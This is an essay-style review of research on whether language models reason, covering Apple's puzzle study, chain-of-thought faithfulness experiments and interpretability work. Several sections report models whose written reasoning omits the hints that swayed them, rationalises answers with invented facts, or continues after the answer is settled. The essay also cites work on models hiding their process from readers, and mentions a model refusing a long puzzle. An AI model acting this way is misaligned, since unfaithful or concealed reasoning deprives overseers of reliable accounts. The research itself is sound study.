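Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that LLM researchers nearly always apply this distinction in one direction, often warning that a system with a high score may lack competence but rarely that one with a low score may have it. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so the word doesn't imply that an LLM knows things as a person does. They see the one-sided warnings as a sign of anthropocentric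 bias, which means holding LLMs to human standards without showing that those standards apply.

### Two ways to underrate a machine

One form of this bias, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, and so overlook outside causes. For example, researchers can test an LLM's grammar by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. LLMs often do better on the second test, because the first also requires answering a question about grammar, which many small children couldn't do even though they would never say "every child have studied".

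Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A system may also need more computation than a test allows, like a student who can solve a problem with pen and paper but not in her head. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model ranked "jars" higher after few repetitions, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

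It can be hard to decide whether the cause of a failure lies outside the ability being tested. In the test about Sam and the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", a researcher made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites later work that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. Telling the models what a person can see through a transparent bag fixed many of them. Perhaps the models could keep track of beliefs and only lacked a fact about bags. But a sceptic can reply that working out what Sam can see is a large part of working out what she believes.

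Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a model is competent merely because its method differs from ours, however well that method works. They would call an LLM competent at addition if it had learned a general method that no person uses, but not if it had memorised a table of sums. Block made a similar distinction when he credited his Martians but not his lookup machine. By this standard, Gemini's rule about colour numbers in the ARC puzzle was poor because it gave the wrong answer on a new grid, not because a person would never have thought of it.

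### Four puzzles from Apple

The best-known argument from failure came from six researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models break down completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles get large enough. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks, partly because people had done better on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, while models had done worse. This suggested that the models had seen the older questions in training. With puzzles, the team could also increase the difficulty by adding pieces without changing the rules. They used four:

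- **Tower of Hanoi.** Disks of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and they can't go backwards.
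- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list and failed any attempt with an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model got 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

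On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, neither kind solved any. Claude with extended reasoning was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255.

Two other results seemed to point to a more serious problem than a limit on length. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. The models also still failed at about the same puzzle size when the team put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues had expected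 following a method to take much less work than finding one. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The result with the algorithm is less clear than it looks. The standard method for the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, and the models could already write it down. Supplying it probably gave them nothing new, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the method, not finding it. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi version really tested whether a model could follow a fixed procedure.

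### Impossible crossings and a joke

Within days, a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was circulating widely. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across. Apple had marked the models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, but Claude and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000.

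Both objections are correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They said the large crossings needed a bigger boat, meaning they could not be solved with the one provided. But the main result still holds. The move list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models also failed at crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen concedes in the reply that the collapse comes well before the token limits.

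A footnote in the reply says that Anthropic's Claude Opus contributed enough to deserve first authorship, and the acknowledgements credit it with most of the writing. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Lawsen recalls a researcher telling him that conference submissions of about this quality were common. The paper he had "intended as obvious satire" had passed for real research. Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply in *Nature* and was among the critics of LLMs who had welcomed Apple's paper, called Lawsen's reply "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. This history is a good reason to check the reply's claims, but the crossings with six pairs are indeed impossible.

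Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made the same objection in earnest and reran part of the experiment. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) reports that from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, then give the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves that it hadn't worked through. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Chan thinks this explains why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, and he calls it good judgement. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give me a reason(ing) model*, offers a similar explanation. He says developers train reasoning models to give an approximate answer, as a person would if they had five minutes for an hour's work.

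This probably explains the shorter reasoning, but it is less convincing as a defence of the answers. A person who judged the task too long would say so and stop, rather than hand in a thousand made-up moves. Tedium also can't explain all the failures, because the models were already failing at eight disks and also failed a crossing that takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be reliable. Chan thinks the ability to write such a program suggests that a model understands the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that these programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They are right about this puzzle, since a model could recall the program. But a sensible person would also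 choose to write a program instead of a thousand moves. A puzzle with new rules and no published solution would be a better test, because a model would have to work out the program.

### One slip in a thousand moves

To solve the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

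Even a small chance of error on each move compounds over so many moves, as it does over the tokens of a long sum. The table shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake, assuming that every move has the same chance of error and that the solver never corrects its mistakes.

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
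| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver who gets 99.9% of moves right would finish the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. Chan says he almost certainly couldn't write out that many moves without an error, and would write a program instead. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in tests of grammar, where researchers may demand near-perfect scores from a network but ignore people's mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people on their puzzles, so we don't know how much better than the models people would have done.

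Still, occasional errors over a long series of moves explain less of the models' failure than they first seem to. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model should have solved the ten-disk puzzle about nine times in 25 attempts, but the models almost never solved it. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error with ten disks typically came within about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate nearer to one in 100 moves. But at that rate Claude would have solved only 73% of the five-disk puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them. Claude also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with 12. If it had been following one rule with occasional slips, it should have got about as far in both.

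Some critics blamed the failures on chance, because an LLM usually picks each token partly at random. The team therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token. The model then never solved the eight-disk puzzle, which it had previously solved 18% of the time, so unlucky choices were not the main problem. Errors could still have compounded, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

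The models were less accurate on larger puzzles, perhaps because they lost track of where the disks were, or because they stopped working through the moves, as Chan observed. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model the current position and asking only for the next move. A person with real disks always has this help because she can see where they are. If a model made almost no mistakes with this help, that would show it could apply the rule but was bad at keeping track of the disks.

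That would answer some criticisms but not others. Slips in a very long list are poor evidence that LLMs can't reason, since good mathematicians also make mistakes in long calculations. But an error rate of one in 100 does support the criticism that an LLM doesn't apply an algorithm reliably. Someone who wants a model to carry out a procedure with 1,000 steps needs all of them to be right. Knowing that a person would fail too is little help, since an ordinary computer program wouldn't.

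### What has changed since 2025

Developers have since replaced all the models Apple tested. In July 2026, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) that Apple's results were wrong, and blamed a quirk in the training of older models. He said the problem was gone from GPT-5.5 onwards. This may well be true, and all the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings may not carry over to the newest models. But Bubeck works for the company that makes GPT-5.5, and the article doesn't explain the quirk or give any scores. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

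Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had published results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that people want a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not they call this reasoning. This standard is useful because researchers can test it without agreeing on a definition of reasoning. A model that solved the puzzle with ten disks in 99 of 100 attempts would come close to meeting the standard for this puzzle, even if nobody knew how it did so.

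Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", the maximum number of steps their training enables them to follow. He says newer models seem to have raised this limit, though unevenly, and that most of the time they probably still haven't learned the algorithm. Success with ten disks would therefore fit both his view and Bubeck's. Measuring how accuracy falls as the puzzle grows would be more informative. A model that got each move right 99.99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, would still solve 12 disks about two-thirds of the time. If a model solved ten disks easily but failed every time at 12, despite having room to write out the answer, Kambhampati's explanation would seem more likely.

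### When a failure counts

Critics often cite fragile performance, meaning success that disappears when a tester changes the task, as evidence that a model cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the argument with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor should start to suspect that she memorised the answers. Similarly, if an LLM solves some problems that require an ability but fails others, the ability may no longer be the best explanation of its successes.

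Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think critics use it too quickly, because a failure may come from how a model receives its input rather than from poor reasoning. For example, LLMs have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word as three tokens ("str", "aw" and "berry") instead of separate letters.

People who can reason also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. LLMs have given that answer even when testers changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash. In both cases, a familiar question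 seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly. But people usually see the mistake about Moses once they are told to reread the question. If a model gives the same wrong answer after rereading the riddle, the human mistake is no longer a reason to excuse the model's.

Critics must also decide which tasks an ability should cover. Someone who thinks that reasoning includes carrying out 1,000 steps without an error will take the ten-disk failures as direct evidence that a model cannot reason, but someone who thinks that reasoning means finding a method will not. Grzankowski and colleagues don't offer a general answer, but they concede that a "sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors" could be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

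A single failure on a short Tower of Hanoi puzzle is much better evidence that a model cannot reason than a single failure on a long one, provided that nothing else caused the failure. A careful solver who gets 99.9% of moves right still fails at ten disks 64% of the time. Even if a system that couldn't reason were certain to fail, it would be only about 1.6 times as likely to fail as the careful solver. With five disks, the careful solver fails just 3% of the time, so the system that couldn't reason would be more than 30 times as likely to fail.

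This makes the three-pair River Crossing the most damaging of Apple's results, although it got less attention than the Tower of Hanoi. It needs only 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them, which fits a deflationary reading. But River Crossing may also be harder despite being shorter, because it requires a search for safe combinations, while anyone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without searching.

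Claude may also have had trouble with the rule about agents. In one attempt with two pairs, it wrote that the rule wasn't clear, restated it correctly, and then wrongly found a violation when both agents were still on the other bank. Researchers could check for this by first asking a model to judge single positions as allowed or forbidden. If it judged them correctly and still couldn't get three pairs across, neither the wording of the rule nor the length of the answer would explain the failure well. Failure to solve the puzzle would be little evidence about whether the model could plan if it had misjudged the positions.

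## Is a model's written reasoning evidence of how it reached its answer?

The suggestion that the rule about agents confused Claude is based on what Claude wrote while working on the puzzle. Researchers often read a chain of thought this way, as a record of where a solution went right or wrong. But a chain of thought is faithful only if it reports what produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that the usual training of reasoning models encourages faithfulness.

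Suppose a model gets the egg problem with 43 boxes and writes "43 × 17 = 731, and 731 − 58 = 673". Researchers can ask whether it solves more such problems when it writes these lines than when it answers at once. They can also test whether the lines affect the answer by changing 731 to 741 and seeing whether the model goes on to write 683. And they can ask whether the lines accurately describe how the model reached its answer, since it might have settled on 673 before it wrote anything. A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that text can agree with an answer without causing it, and can cause the answer while leaving out something in the prompt that mattered.

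Researchers disagree about why writing out their reasoning helps models on many problems, but hardly anyone disputes that it does. Even Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* against calling this text "thinking", describe the improvement as "beyond dispute".

### Dots in place of words

Writing out reasoning might help a model because the words spell out useful steps, or only because the model does more computation before it answers. To separate these explanations, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small network to write rows of dots instead of words. The network had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The list 05, 75, 22, 13 does, because the tens digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1), and so do the ones digits (5 + 2 + 3).

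When the list had 12 numbers, a network that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, while a network that wrote dots first was right every time. A reader learns nothing from the dots, but the network still computes something at each one and can use the results later. For example, it can add a different pair of numbers at each dot.

The network needed special training to do this. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written working that added up every pair in a fixed order. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks that answered at once. Dots also didn't help when the written examples adapted their working to the particular numbers, as a person would. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with dots on ordinary benchmarks.

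Some newer models do gain from dots. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that had no special training with dots. On problems such as "if a is 51 and b is 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?", dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (21% to 24%). Counting "1 2 3 4 5" worked about as well as dots.

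So a model can do useful work that its text doesn't mention, and an improvement from writing doesn't prove that the written steps caused it. But dots can't do everything that words can. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it produces a token. Dots let it do more work in parallel, but according to the theoretical results that Pfau and colleagues review, they don't let it carry out an ever longer series of steps that each depend on the one before.

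Suppose a model has to track a coin hidden under one of several cups through a long list of swaps. If it writes down the coin's position after every swap, it can start each step from the last position it wrote. If it writes dots instead, it has to work out the final position without these notes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can do that for arbitrarily long lists.

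A chain of thought could be essential to reaching an answer without explaining how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the chain as stored intermediate results, which let a computation continue from one token to the next. In the egg problem, the number 731 could be such a result even if the surrounding words described the computation inaccurately.

### Right answers after the wrong working

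Kambhampati's group went further and trained models on text about a different problem from the one they had to solve. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks saw only the maze and the correct path. Others also saw a trace, a record of each square considered by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. For a third set of networks, the team swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with the trace from another maze, followed by its own correct path.

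The table shows how often the networks found a valid path. All of them had trained on the first type of maze, which has no loops.

| Training examples | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped trace, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The networks trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on the caves. None of the traces the first group wrote was valid for the maze being solved, according to a program that replayed each trace and checked for steps that broke the algorithm's rules.

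This is strong evidence that text doesn't have to be relevant to improve answers, but weaker evidence about models that learned from relevant text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a separate network instead of replacing what a working model had written. That network could learn from the start that the text had nothing to do with the maze, and it may have used the text much as Pfau's network used dots. The network trained on correct traces may still have relied on them. When it solved a familiar type of maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time.

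The match was weaker on harder problems. When the team trained a network on fewer mazes and tested it on ones that needed longer searches than any it had seen, the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 88% to 52%. The team also tried rewarding networks for correct paths regardless of the trace, which is close to how developers train reasoning models. The accuracy of one network, trained on a different type of maze, rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Izmailov's doubt looks justified for that network, but the traces of the network in the table stayed almost entirely valid under the same training.

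One objection is that these are toy models, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no training on anything but mazes. An LLM starts from an enormous amount of human writing, in which the working usually has something to do with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered this by further training Qwen3 8B, an existing LLM with 8 billion parameters, and got largely similar results. They acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the finding to grade-school mathematics, where models trained on swapped working still solved 82% of familiar kinds of problem. But it also cautions against concluding that chains of thought don't matter, because a model that writes invalid steps may still be doing something useful internally.

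### How many of the steps matter

For models that people actually use, it is more informative to alter the model's own written reasoning and measure the effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, did this with open reasoning models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025). They slightly changed the numbers in one step at a time, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, since a step that matters may seem useless when the earlier steps already contain the same information.

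A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 60% in the first test and from 50% to 40% in the second, the score is (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average.

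On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly. So the answer depends on a fairly small part of the written reasoning.

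A decorative step isn't necessarily a false one. A mathematician's notebook may contain two honest failed attempts before the proof, and removing them wouldn't affect the proof. A model might also notice that 43 × 17 isn't 741 and ignore the altered number, which would be good reasoning but would earn the step a low score. Ignored checks are more worrying, because a person who reads "let me verify this" would assume that the check affected the answer. In one of the team's examples, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and a later step checked the work correctly, but the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

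Zhao and colleagues describe their score as approximate and limited mainly to mathematics. The score also can't show whether the steps that matter are a complete account, because altering the written steps doesn't reveal any that the model left out.

### What models leave out

Researchers look for omissions by adding something to the prompt that they know should affect the answer. For example, they might tell the model that a professor thinks the answer to a multiple-choice science question is C. If the model answers A without this hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. A chain of thought that gives only scientific reasons for C has left out something important, even if those reasons are correct.

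Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this type in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the share of cases in which the models' reasoning mentioned using a hint was often below 20%, but much higher in some settings. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found similar variation. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the cue between 0% and 59% of the time, depending on the type of cue. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, never exceeded 7%. Training models to reason at length may therefore make their written reasoning mention such influences more often, though still unreliably.

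Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an LLM judge rated 69.7% of chains of thought as faithful, while a second automatic method gave 82.6%. It also reports that, by a rough keyword count, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers.

Critics can say that planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked each question both ways round, for example "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and "Does Buffalo, New York have larger area than Lota, Chile?" Only one answer can be yes. Each model answered both questions in 7,400 such pairs, ten times each.

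They counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers matched and the model also leaned towards that answer on similar questions. A model answering at random would meet the first condition only about 4% of the time. Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of unfaithful pairs was 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. It was lowest, at 3.2%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning.

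The models often used different facts to support the two answers. They gave release dates ranging from 1987 to 2013 for the same film, or used a city's official limits in one answer and its wider area in the other. Each chain of thought looked sensible by itself. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models leaned towards yes or no from the start and then found reasons. They acknowledge that the wording of the question might instead have affected which facts the models recalled, and that those facts then determined the answer. If so, the written reasoning could accurately show how the models reached their answers, even though the facts they recalled were unreliable.

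Giving Claude more room to write out its reasoning didn't always help. With a high limit, it sometimes made up grounds for answering a question that it had declined to answer under a low limit because it lacked information.

### Hard problems and easy ones

A model has little need for written reasoning when it already has the answer, so the reasoning might be better evidence of how the model reached its answer when a problem is too hard to solve without it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mostly requires recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

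The team cut off each chain of thought at various points and forced the model to answer. They also gave the same unfinished text to a second LLM and asked it to identify which answer, if any, the text was heading towards. On the MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 could usually give its eventual answer almost as soon as it started writing, well before the second LLM could identify that answer from the text. DeepSeek-R1 then kept writing as if it were still undecided. On the science questions, both models started near chance and improved together.

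Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the average difference between how fast the model's forced answers improved and how fast the reader's guesses did, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.51 on MMLU and 0.01 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.33 and 0.19, so the text was a noticeably imperfect guide even on the harder set. In tests of nine smaller open models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found that chains of thought often continue after the model has settled on an answer.

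These results suggest that people should be more willing to trust a chain of thought on a hard problem than on an easy one. But the comparison concerns when an answer becomes visible in the text, not whether the reasons for it are sound or complete. In the maze experiments, for example, the irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, so those networks depended on writing something, but what they wrote was still wrong every time. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, even models trained only on valid working gave invalid working with 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems.

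Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a model can't do a task without a chain of thought, it struggles to hide what it is doing from a reader unless it gets a lot of help. This is a reason to expect the text to contain clues about how the model reached its answer, though a reader may have to look for them among many steps that didn't contribute to it.

### Mumbling or reasoning

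Kambhampati offers an explanation for why text can help even when it is wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are LLMs with more specific training and "no extra magic". In his view, they still answer by approximate retrieval, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. An LLM turns its training text into numerical representations in which related pieces of text lie close together. Unlike a search engine, which finds an existing page, it can combine many examples that each partly resemble the question into an answer that may be new, even though the model didn't derive it.

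On this account, the chain of thought is text that makes the model more likely to produce the right answer. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Someone trying to remember a colleague's name may mutter "Martin, Marcus, something with an M" until she thinks of Marianne. The muttering helps her remember the name, but it isn't an argument that the name is right. In a chain of thought, related words may work better than unrelated ones, but they needn't be true, and sometimes a string of dots is enough.

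Kambhampati and colleagues also state the idea formally, as a speculative proposal. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Training then teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task, but doesn't require A to make sense to a person. They point out that DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and that its accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable English.

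The account fits the results with dots and swapped traces well. It also explains why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so collect many successful examples for training. But someone who thinks the models reason would expect the same pattern, because checking answers also helps reward sound reasoning. Satisfying the formula's inequality doesn't show whether a model is deriving its answer or mumbling, because a correct derivation raises the chance of a right answer at least as much as mumbling does.

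Kambhampati also argues that LLMs don't really reason step by step, because describing the steps before giving the solution would be much harder for them than guessing the solution. This is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but much less so for the coin under the cups, where each step is easy and guessing where the coin ends up is nearly hopeless. Zhao's results are also hard to explain on his view, since changing a number in an important step did change the answer. He could reply that a different number makes the model retrieve different material from memory, but then he would have to say what result would count against retrieval.

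Bubeck takes the opposite view. When Quanta asked whether OpenAI's model had used outside tools for its 2026 proof about the unit distance problem, he replied that the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said. Quanta notes that OpenAI had instead released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy.

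Mathematicians can check the proof from a summary, but the summary is poor evidence that the model reasons like a person. People who rewrite a long, messy text to make it readable will make it look more like human reasoning, and may leave out the repetitions, odd jumps and steps that didn't contribute to the answer, which are what this dispute is about. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a model's answers more after seeing its chain of thought or a summary of it, whether the answers were right or wrong.

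Bubeck's side could reply that people give unreliable accounts of their reasoning too. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to support the claim that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they thought. A shopper who picks a jar because it is at eye level may sincerely say that she prefers the brand. Such mistakes don't show that people can't reason, so a model's unfaithful text is weak evidence that the model can't.

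But this reply also weakens Bubeck's own case, because if an account of a real process can be wrong, a convincing account can't prove that the process took place. The comparison also fits a model's final answer better than its chain of thought. The shopper explains her choice after making it, as a model does in its final answer, but a chain of thought comes before the answer, like rough work on paper. When a person multiplies 43 by 17 on paper, the figures she writes down usually determine her result, so it is fair to expect the same of a model that supposedly reasons as she does.

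For now, only the companies that hold the raw text can test this on the models behind the new proofs. They could replace an important intermediate result with a false one on the same subject and let the model continue. If the text works like mumbling, the model should often do almost as well with the false result as with the true one. A model that reasons from what it has written should either notice the error or end up with a different proof.

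## Does looking inside the model settle the question?

Researchers can test a model's written working by changing a number in it. They can also make the same kind of change inside the network, where they don't have to rely on anything the model writes. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the activations aren't labelled, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what different patterns represent and how the network uses them.

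### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers can read activations with a probe, a small program they train to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not be using it. Similarly, a recording of someone adding up a bill aloud might reveal where she grew up through her accent, but her accent plays no part in the addition.

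Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a network uses it. They replace the pattern for one fact with the pattern for another and see whether the network answers as if the second fact were true. If it does, the pattern helped produce the answer.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on Othello-GPT, the small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of enemy discs that it traps, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as squares such as E3, without the rules or any description of the board.

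After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The team also trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't been trained on, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

A probe then classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Probes trained on a network with random parameters were wrong only about 26% of the time. Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so a probe that beats guessing is weak evidence by itself.

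The team therefore edited the network's activations until the probe's reading for one square changed, then let the network continue. They compared its top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorization can't easily explain that result, because the training games contained no such positions.

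This is fairly strong evidence that the network relies on its internal board, which Krakauer and colleagues had doubted. But it doesn't refute the description of that board as a "bag of heuristics". A network could build an accurate board from hundreds of narrow rules, each covering a few squares in a few situations, and then use it to choose moves.

The 2022 probe was also complex enough that it might have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Nanda and colleagues later found a closely related representation that is linear (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). This makes it less likely that the board state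 came from the probe and not the model.

### Steps that a model doesn't write down

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model from 30 million "features", many of which become active for something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by changing features in Claude itself.

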